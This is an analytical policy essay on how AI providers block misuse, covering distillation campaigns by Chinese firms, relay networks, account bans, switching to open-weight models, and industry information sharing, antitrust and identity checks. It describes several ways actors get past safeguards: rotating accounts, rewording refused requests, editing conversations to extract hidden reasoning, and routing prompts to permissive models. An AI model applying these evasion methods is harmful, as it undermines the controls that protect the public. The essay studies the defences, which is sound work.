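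Fable's safeguards responded to the content of requests, so Zhipu had to use a different model for hacking skills, whereas Alibaba only had to replace its accounts. Zhipu's case is unusually good evidence that a safeguard can change a determined customer's plans, because the provider learned why the refused requests stopped, when usually it can see only that they did.

The result was less satisfactory for everyone else, because although Fable's solutions stayed out of Zhipu's training data, another leading model's solutions may have replaced them. How much this changed the uplift to Zhipu depends on how good the other model was at hacking and how often it refused, and Anthropic reported neither. The other model's provider could presumably have seen the campaign on its own service, but not the part that used Fable.

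Opus 4.6's role is also awkward for Anthropic. In the case of the bird flu researcher, Anthropic could argue that its less protected models were too weak at biology to matter much. That argument is weaker here because grading solutions takes less skill than finding them, so an older model can be useful for grading even when it couldn't do the original work. A provider that judges an old model safe because of what it can do alone may overlook how much it can help a stronger one.

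### From single accounts to whole networks

In February, Anthropic described relay networks that replace each banned account with a new one, with accounts spread across its own API and other companies' clouds and no single point of failure. It now says that instead of banning relay accounts one by one, it works to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation so that it can act against everything the organisation is using.

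Banning accounts individually can help a relay. If a provider closes ten of the relay's 5,000 accounts, the operator can compare them with the 4,990 that still work and learn what gave the ten away. A provider that waits until it has mapped the network can close all 5,000 together and reveal less. But the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime, almost 3 million a day at Alibaba's peak rate. Waiting makes sense only if the investigators work quickly or can make the answers less useful while they watch.

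Knowing which organisation is behind the accounts also helps after the ban. To make Claude write out its reasoning, Alibaba's system attached the same instruction to every request. Anthropic could look for that instruction in traffic from accounts it had never connected with Alibaba, much as Google could search for PROMPTSPY's prompt after revoking its key. If Anthropic knew only that 5,000 accounts had used suspicious payment cards, it would have to start again when the next pool of accounts used different cards.

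Shared relays make this kind of attribution difficult, though. The network that carried Alibaba's requests also carried DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, so knowing who runs a relay isn't enough to identify who sent each request. A provider that attributed all of the network's traffic to its largest customer would overstate that customer's campaign and overlook the others. Anthropic reports a separate total for each company, so it evidently sorted at least some of the traffic, but it does not explain how it divided the accounts the companies shared.

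Other defences don't depend on recognising the customer. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract training data, and strengthened them around the launch of Fable 5. With Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning. The restriction may inconvenience some honest developers who edit earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

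### Whether the enforcement protects commerce or safety

There is good reason to suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic sells Claude and companies that copy Claude can become cheaper competitors. According to 林, Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, and complained that unauthorised distillation lets rivals shorten development and possibly charge less. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict the use of Claude to build competing models, however safe those models are.

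Chinese critics make a broader version of this objection. China's commerce ministry said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Tian is right that the method is common, but the objection doesn't address the alleged use of stolen cards and false identities. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended distillation as a way of learning but said companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract.

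Anthropic concludes that its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from Claude. A model trained on millions of Claude's answers to programming questions will learn to program, but its training data will contain few examples of Claude refusing to write ransomware. Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything.

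If that result holds, providers cannot keep dangerous abilities from spreading through distillation by filtering only dangerous requests. They also have to stop the harmless-looking ones. But Anthropic reported the result without figures, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how much skill the student already had. The student's developer can also train its own safeguards into the model. The risk is greatest when the developer releases the student's weights openly, because nobody can then revoke access if the safeguards are poor.

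The safety argument fits some campaigns better than others. Zhipu wanted hacking skills and chose its teacher model partly for its weak safeguards, so stopping it would serve safety even if Zhipu sold nothing. Alibaba mostly wanted skills in software engineering and long autonomous tasks, which are useful to attackers but are also what paying customers want most. As part of its earlier campaign, DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. This raises concerns about free expression but has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

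Anthropic also has a policy motive for acting against distillation. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and argues that distillation lets Chinese companies close a gap the controls are meant to preserve. Someone who thinks the controls are a mistake will find this argument for enforcement unconvincing, however strong the evidence of fraud.

The case for closing relays is stronger than the case against distillation, because it doesn't depend on how the student model turns out. The relays that supply AI companies can also carry requests from hackers, weapons researchers and fraudsters, under accounts that hide who they are. But many of a relay's customers may be ordinary programmers and students in excluded countries, who also lose access when it closes and can't appeal because they have no account of their own.

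## What a block achieves when other routes are open

Alibaba and Zhipu both carried on after Anthropic blocked them, but only Zhipu had to do without the model it wanted. A blocked actor that switches to another route can end up as well off as before or noticeably worse off.

### Nine blocks compared

The table covers nine blocks from seven cases. "Not reported" means that neither the provider nor an outside investigator has published the answer.

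| Case | What the provider blocked | What the actor turned to | How soon | Automatic switch | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | A stolen key | More stolen keys | Soon, but no figure reported | Not reported | None reported |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini keys or accounts | Not reported, though the operators could send a new key | Not reported | No, the operators had to act | Locking the app in place, until a new key arrived |
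| Mexican breach, tax authority | Requests to Claude | Claude again, with a new explanation | About 40 minutes | No | None apparent |
| Mexican breach, after its discovery | Accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Biology platform, before the bans | Sensitive biology requests | A competitor's model | Immediately | Yes | Not reported, as nobody has said whether that model answered |
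| Biology platform, after the bans | Accounts and relay networks | Accounts under new identities | Within days | Not reported | None reported |
| Bird flu researcher | High-risk requests to stronger Claude models | Claude's weakest models | Not reported | Not reported | Expert-level help with biology |
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 accounts | A second pool of accounts | "Quickly" | Not reported | None reported |
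| Zhipu | Hacking requests to Fable | Opus 4.6 and another US company's model | Not reported | No, employees chose the models | Fable's solutions, though the quality of the replacements is unknown |

Nobody reports that an actor permanently lost an ability after a provider closed their keys or accounts, so this kind of block seems mainly to delay actors. Classifiers led the bird flu researcher and Zhipu to switch to other models, but the Mexican attacker got past a refusal within the hour without changing account or model.

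These cases probably exaggerate how often blocked people return. Anthropic describes the operations in its September report as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse. Investigators also have no return to document when someone gives up after a single ban. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in half a year doesn't show how many of the banned users opened another account.

### The argument that blocking is futile

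A sceptic could argue that one provider's block achieves nothing, for four reasons:

1. The blocked actor can reach another route to a model.
2. That route will serve the request.
3. The model it leads to is about as capable.
4. Switching costs little.

If all four are true of the same actor, the block only changes who answers the request; otherwise, the actor loses something.

### Reaching another route

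People who prepare for a ban can work around it. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who used custom software to mass-produce fake political news and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. By the time Anthropic banned the weapons developers in Yemen, they had built simulation software that ran offline and didn't need a Claude account.

Other actors had no such alternative. Copies of PROMPTFLUX could not replace their one fixed key. The actor who wanted an unreleased Claude model never reached it, and a stolen key for a rival's model would not have been a substitute. The sceptic's argument therefore holds for models that anyone can buy, but is much weaker for a model that its developer has not released.

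### Whether the next provider will answer

Suppose three providers each stop 90% of one type of harmful request, and an actor tries all three. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three stop a given request is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The other 27.1% of requests get past at least one provider. If all three stop the same requests, only 10% get through, and the actor gains nothing by trying the second and third.

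Three providers that each miss 10% of misuse can let through at most 30% between them, and independent mistakes would come close to that, at about 27%. Real providers probably fall somewhere between making the same mistakes and making independent ones, because they look for many of the same dangers but write different rules and build different classifiers.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the providers are equally strict. If one of them stops only half of the requests, 59.5% get through. If the actor can also run an open-weight model with no filter, all of them get through. Actors also don't have to try providers at random. The developer of the biology platform, for example, tested that forbidden prompts went to permissive models.

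The example also allows only one attempt per provider. If each rewording of a request has an independent 10% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries ten rewordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer without leaving the first provider. Research on combining models suggests that an attacker can also divide a task among several models, each of which would refuse the whole task.

Tests of open-weight models support doubts about how much a block achieves when other routes are open. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with the hacking tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but repeating the request a few times got it to comply.

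An actor who gets an answer may still not get the one they wanted. Anthropic removed an account that a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used to produce propaganda for a local radio station. The operator had asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator changed the text to rely on anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but the refusal apparently kept those people's names out of it, which may have mattered a great deal to them.

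### How capable the alternative is

Nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model, so a provider that blocks a user can withhold only what its own model can do and the best open-weight model can't.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

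Earlier estimates for 2026 were somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models could complete. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

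The choice of test explains some of this disagreement. The undated analysis *how far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on those with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate the gap.

Most of the cases in the table involve a particular skill, not general ability. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in October 2026 and matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates are based on different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap widened over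 the summer.

A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 weaknesses in software that the Chrome browser uses. The most capable models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

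Averages can also make the weaker model look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a blocked attacker doesn't get that version. If Fable refuses to help with a break-in, Kimi K3 may be more helpful to the attacker because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The block still leaves an attacker who switches to Kimi K3 with considerably less capability than an unguarded Fable would provide.

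That difference is shrinking as open-weight models keep improving, and their current abilities are also worrying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. No provider's ban could have prevented someone with suitable hardware from doing the same.

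AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A six-month delay does little for a hospital that doesn't use it to update its computers. Developers of open-weight models can add to the delay by postponing a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but only for two weeks.

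Blocking can also affect the size of the gap. Zhipu might have made GLM-5.3 better at hacking if it had been able to train on Fable's solutions, though nobody has measured how much better. The hacking tests also don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology, since AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities.

### What switching costs

A fallback can make each switch take almost no effort, but somebody has to build it and keep accounts working. Suppose a misuser has one account at a time, each account lasts ten days, and replacing it takes two. The misuser then has access for ten days out of every twelve, or 83% of the time. If the provider bans each account after one day, access falls to one day in three, or 33%, and the misuser needs about 122 accounts a year instead of 30.

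This calculation assumes that the misuser starts looking for a new account only after losing the old one. With three accounts started a day apart, one would always be working, even if each lasted one day and took two days to replace. Someone rotating through 29 accounts would hardly be affected by a ban unless the provider closed them all at once.

The percentages also weight every day of access equally, although an interruption affects some uses more than others. Malware that copies documents as their owners write them misses anything written while it is cut off, whereas a scientist drafting a grant application may just finish two days late. A distiller with 33% access would still get a third of its training data, or more if it sent requests faster while its accounts worked.

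People can pay relays to avoid these delays, but they can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic describes GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic login details for sale to other relays. A banned user who turned to this group would have paid for the wrong model and might also have lost another account.

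The open-weight alternative is often cheaper than the model the actor has lost. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price supports scepticism about blocking, but the cheapest model also got less far in the test. The main drawback of switching for an attacker may be that a weaker model needs more attempts.

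### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

Nobody has published a count of AI misuse across all providers before and after a wave of bans. Researchers have made a similar comparison for "booters", websites that flood a victim's site with traffic for a fee so that real visitors can't reach it. Like relays, booters rent out a capability that customers could not easily set up themselves, and police have repeatedly closed many at once.

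In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the effect using data from two internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. Traffic to the third-party servers that booters use to amplify their attacks fell immediately, but the takedown had no significant effect on the traffic that reached victims or on the number of attacks. An AI provider that measures only the requests it refuses could similarly mistake a fall in those requests for a fall in harm.

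A larger operation in December 2022 had a clearer effect. *Taking Down Booters*, a blog account of the research on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that attack volumes fell by 20–40% worldwide and recovered after about six weeks, in some cases to above their earlier level. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Collier and colleagues, also concludes that the effect lasted around six weeks at most. Even if volumes had stayed 40% down for all six weeks, the operation would have prevented only about two and a half weeks of normal attacks. A second wave of takedowns in May 2023 made almost no measurable difference.

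According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the two major booters survived both waves without growing much, and many smaller services made up the loss. This suggests that closing the largest relays would not end the resale of AI access, because a new relay operator can probably gather accounts and payment cards much as a new booter operator gathers servers.

The comparison with booters is weaker for the models themselves, because a criminal can start another booter in weeks but can't train another Fable. Relays that sell access to Fable also all depend on its developer, which can strengthen its classifiers for all of them at once. The booter evidence therefore suggests that account bans and relay closures reduce misuse temporarily, but it is weak evidence about restrictions built into a model's service.

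### Account bans in an estimate of uplift

A block that only delays people can still prevent harm if they give up before they succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this effect. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

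The imaginary developer pays testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Banning them would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded time. A separate team works out how much to add by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods, which the testers cannot use. This adjustment would matter a great deal in practice because many relays use stolen cards and false identities.

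The expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The model's uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* without the assistant. (The printed formula for the world without it contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

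The estimate measures the effect of safeguards as lost time. Someone who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day would take *r/Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, they would need *r/Q + E(r)* days for the same chance of success, where *E(r)* includes the time spent getting past refusals and replacing banned accounts.

In a made-up example, a hundred people attempt a harmful project each year, and everyone who persists long enough succeeds. The last row adds an open-weight model, which the paper does not include.

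| Route | Days needed | People who last that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30 |
| Assistant with refusals but no bans | 30 | 15 |
| Assistant with refusals and bans | 50 | 5 |
| Open-weight model | 35 | 12 |

Without the open-weight model, bans reduce successes from 15 to 5, and the assistant's uplift from 14 to 4. With it, people facing a 50-day project switch to the 35-day route, and 12 of them succeed. The bans then prevent three successes instead of ten. Stricter bans would prevent no more, because the assistant is no longer the fastest route.

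The example also shows that low uplift does not mean low risk. If the open-weight model is available even without the protected assistant, 12 attacks a year succeed either way, and the assistant's provider could truthfully report zero uplift. The provider would have done its part, but someone else would have to deal with those attacks.

Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep sending the same requests to the same assistant and accept the delay, and that the assistant changes only how long things take. Few of the actors in the table fit this description. If four days of work by the biology platform's developer restored access for 40 scientists, each ban would take up about two and a half hours per person, far less than one would estimate from a tester working alone.

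Their model does help in judging how fast a provider must react. They simulate the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to finish their projects. A developer that responds within a month is therefore fast enough. A new relay selling ready-made accounts could similarly undermine a safety case that relies on bans. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that such a safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

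### Evidence, deterrence and responsibility

A refused request can give the provider useful evidence even if another company answers it, but only if somebody connects the refusals in time. In the three-provider example, whichever company the actor tries first refuses nine out of ten harmful requests. A refusal of this kind led to the discovery of the biology platform, whereas it was outsiders who discovered the Mexican breach.

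A ban also produces evidence that can help the provider recognize the same operation if it returns. Anthropic expected the fake-news producer in Bangladesh to try to return, so it built detectors for the operation's habits, which included asking for headlines in fixed batches of 15. The producer could easily change the batch size, but would first have to guess that this pattern had exposed the operation.

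Evidence of deterrence is scarce because people who give up can no longer be observed. Clymer and colleagues describe the effect with a curve of how long people will persist, but its numbers come from expert judgement. A curious teenager will probably give up sooner than a criminal group with a supply of stolen keys, but whether the teenager gives up at all depends partly on how easy it is to get another provider's chatbot to comply.

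A provider also has a reason to refuse even if the misuse will happen anyway. A pharmacist is right not to sell poison to a customer who has announced a murder, even if the pharmacy next door will sell it. The second pharmacist could also use the excuse that someone else would have sold it, and if both accept that excuse, the customer can buy poison from either. Similarly, each provider's block looks futile partly because the provider expects the others not to block.

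This duty applies most clearly when a provider would knowingly be helping with serious harm. It does not make a provider responsible for failing to recognise HONESTCUE's request for a program that prints a greeting as misuse, and it does not settle how much a provider may demand of innocent people. Turning away the poisoner does not burden other customers, but a classifier that stops toxicologists from working does, as does a mistaken ban that closes 60 accounts at a company like Belo. To justify such burdens, a provider needs some reason to think that the measure prevents harm, which is hardest to show when anyone can download a similarly capable model with no filter.

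## Cooperation between providers, identity checks and law

A refusal does more good if the next provider has been warned, or if the blocked customer can't open an account there under another name. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to share information about misuse and to check the identities of more customers, and members of Congress proposed laws to encourage the sharing. Most of these measures are voluntary, and few affect relays, gateways or people who run open-weight models themselves.

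### What providers tell each other

American developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses (such as jailbreaks), threats (including possible threat actors and the technical signs of an attack), and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve their monitoring or build profiles of threat actors.

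The Frontier Model Forum has published little evidence of what its information-sharing agreement has achieved. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols in the first year. Neither document gives the number of warnings sent or accounts closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has ever stopped a customer banned by one member from moving to another.

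In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. Sharing information is useful because distillers spread campaigns over several providers so that none of them sees the whole, according to a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. When a provider blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another.

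The advisory and Anthropic's own reports accuse partly different companies. The agencies say StepFun, a Chinese developer that Anthropic did not accuse, distilled both Claude and GPT models. Anthropic accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six companies the agencies list. The agencies and Anthropic may have chosen to publish different cases, but neither list looks complete. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models that began in the first week of July. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all collecting answers from Claude that month. By comparing records, OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether the same networks or techniques appeared at both companies.

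Companies also warn each other directly. In the clearest documented success, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about an offender, whose Kenyan political posts Anthropic then found and removed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*, Anthropic sends technical signs of distillation to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

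Published reports also reach companies outside such arrangements, though attackers can read them too. Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking espionage group to the known group Midnight Blizzard, partly because its findings were consistent with public reporting. Microsoft had already described the group's method of infecting hotel guests' devices.

| What a provider could share | Example | How the recipient could use it | Main weakness |
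|---|---|---|---|
| A method | A jailbreak that defeats a classifier | Test and strengthen its own safeguards | Doesn't identify who used it |
| A technical indicator | The network addresses of a relay | Search its own traffic for the relay | Attackers can change addresses, and innocent people may share them |
| A fingerprint of a prompt | The instruction that Alibaba attached to every request | Find the same text under other accounts | A small change in wording defeats it |
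| An identity | The name or payment details of a banned customer | Recognise a new account | The details may be false or stolen |

A prompt fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but the text is hard to recover from the code. Anthropic could send OpenAI the hash of a malicious instruction to compare with hashes of its own traffic, without either company showing the other a customer's messages. This works only if both companies hash the same passage. Alibaba attached its instruction to millions of different questions, so hashes of whole requests would not match. Under zero data retention, the recipient could check only new requests as they arrived.

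Sharing identities raises the strongest privacy objection. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, told competition regulators that privacy risks grow when companies combine and match their data. It recommended data minimisation, which means handling no more personal data than the purpose requires. For a relay with a dozen unrelated customers, minimisation would mean sharing the relay's addresses but not what the customers wrote. Minimisation helps less when the useful fact is a person's name. European data protection law also restricts how private companies use data about criminal offences, so a record that someone "attempted fraud" is legally riskier to pass on than a jailbreak.

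### Competition law

American antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between rivals and can treat a joint refusal to serve someone as an illegal boycott. A provider that receives a warning, checks its own records and bans the customer therefore faces less legal risk than two providers that agree in advance to refuse the same person. Company lawyers have to judge the cases between these two, often while the misuse continues.

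Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that fear of these laws is a central reason developers don't cooperate more. It quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report if members exchange signs of distillation but don't plan a joint response.

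The law has become less clear since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance and acknowledged that the withdrawal had left companies without any. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

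Cybersecurity law offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies were still nervous, partly because the statement didn't protect them from private lawsuits or state law, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. That law covers conventional cybersecurity, so it might well apply to a warning about network addresses used in a break-in, but probably not to one about a paying customer who asks too many questions. The exemption's future is also uncertain. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections were helping to hold up its long-term renewal.

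U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar exemption for AI in July. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with biological or cyber weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Cloud companies and gateways could use it as well as model developers. The list would cover the Mexican water utility's case but probably not the Kenyan posts or the fake dating apps, so the exemption might not help with the kind of tip that has worked best so far.

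The bill also requires companies to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they met this requirement. That could be difficult for distillation, the subject they seem most eager to discuss, because the provider is protecting its revenue as well as public safety.

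The Just Security article supporting the proposal comes from people who helped develop it, so they have an interest in it. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries, as well as the law, limit cooperation. The law can't prevent all cooperation, since OpenAI warned Anthropic without the exemption. The exemption's main effect would probably be to let engineers contact each other within hours, without waiting for a legal review.

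The proposed antitrust exemption faced resistance by autumn. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. AI companies also asked for a much broader one that would let them slow development together, which the administration scorned, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that state attorneys general opposed fixed exemptions for sharing information and preferred to judge each arrangement as a whole. Their approach guards better against abuse, but it preserves the legal uncertainty that leads lawyers to advise against sharing.

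### Checking who the customer is

Sharing an identity helps only if the identity is real. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models through the API. A representative shows a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI serves, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

That limit matters because relays need so many accounts. Someone who wants five verified organisations at once needs five people willing to show their documents. Alibaba's first pool would have needed nearly 5,000 people. But a large buyer can pay for that many identities. At an invented price of $30 each, 5,000 borrowed identities would cost $150,000. That is a fifth of a cent per exchange over 75 million exchanges, about half of Alibaba's reported total. The same check might stop a lone fraudster who has only one passport and doesn't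 want to show it.

An identity check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions resold accounts among the distillers' tools, and the three agencies describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A stolen key is worse, because the thief benefits from the owner's verification. If the provider relaxes its safeguards for verified customers, their keys also become more valuable to steal.

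Repeated checks would catch some of this. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. A provider could ask for identification only when it sees these signs, which would spare most customers the check. Anthropic already reserves the right to demand identification from suspicious accounts. After its first distillation report, the company also tightened verification for educational, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often used.

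Those accounts also belong to the people who find it hardest to prove who they are. A recent graduate may have no institutional email address, a two-person start-up may have no registered office, and a refugee may have no passport that the software accepts. None of them has done anything suspicious, yet an experienced fraudster will probably have better documents. Identity checks can also endanger honest users, such as a journalist investigating their own government, if the provider or its contractor leaks their documents.

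Providers should ask for proof of identity only where the possible harm justifies it. A garden tool maker shouldn't need a passport to translate a manual, but a provider can reasonably ask more of someone who wants detailed help with virology. For people without standard documents, a provider could accept a reference from an employer or university, or offer a supervised account with lower limits. These alternatives take staff time, which is presumably why providers usually ask for a passport scan.

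### Access for trusted users

In trusted access programmes, providers vet customers before giving them access to a model's riskiest abilities, whereas they usually serve everyone and ban those who misuse the model. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites two programmes that help security specialists find and repair weaknesses: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

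Anthropic started Glasswing when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking skills. More than 40 companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, received access to the model for defensive work only. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the US government's request.

There is some evidence that withholding a model works. The actor who sought an unreleased Claude model never gained access to it, whereas one stolen key would have been enough to reach a public model. But a single failed campaign doesn't show whether the restriction would stop a patient intelligence service, and each additional partner with access is another place someone could steal it from.

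Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition policy journal ProMarket, objects that such a programme can favour companies that are already powerful. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser while smaller rivals could not, and the security company CrowdStrike got access but its smaller competitors did not. Singh warns that a court might see the programme as a joint refusal to deal. Singh also points out that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but the feared large-scale harms never appeared.

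She proposes a review by the Justice Department, which could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and what partners may do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department reviewed several medical suppliers' plans on a faster timetable. Just Security considers such reviews too slow for AI. They are too slow for warnings about an attack in progress, but a programme that lasts for months can wait for one. The objection about small companies would remain even if Glasswing were legal, and the simplest answer is to publish the criteria for access and let anyone who meets them join.

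Restricting a model also achieves less if a competitor sells an equally capable one. Just Security points out that a Chinese developer that cannot access one leading model can distill another. A hacker can likewise switch to another model. Providers could agree to hold back comparable models for the same period, but that resembles an agreement to restrict supply, which antitrust law treats severely. The Senate bill would permit it if the companies told the Justice Department beforehand.

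### Duties on clouds, gateways and resellers

In the United States, the proposals of 2026 rely mostly on voluntary action or on punishing foreign companies. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House announced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation. As Johnson notes, the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary collaboration on open models. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and calling for trade sanctions on the Chinese companies involved. Sanctions might deter Alibaba, which has a global business to lose, but they would have little effect on a relay that can quickly change its name.

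In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. It had not made the rule final when the Biden administration left office a year later. The proposal covered rented computing on which customers run software of their choice, so it probably would not have applied to a service that only sells a finished model's answers. It would have applied to foreign customers who rent American servers to run open-weight models, whom model providers cannot reach.

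The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out ways to comply, including filtering requests, limiting early API access to vetted users and delaying the release of a model's parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. The code doesn't require developers to warn competitors about a banned customer. Its duties apply to model developers, so they generally wouldn't cover a gateway that only forwards requests.

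The three American agencies want gateways to share information with model developers and cloud providers, but they also describe third-party aggregators that automatically obscure who their users are. Honest and dishonest gateways can look alike to a model developer because both send many people's requests through one account.

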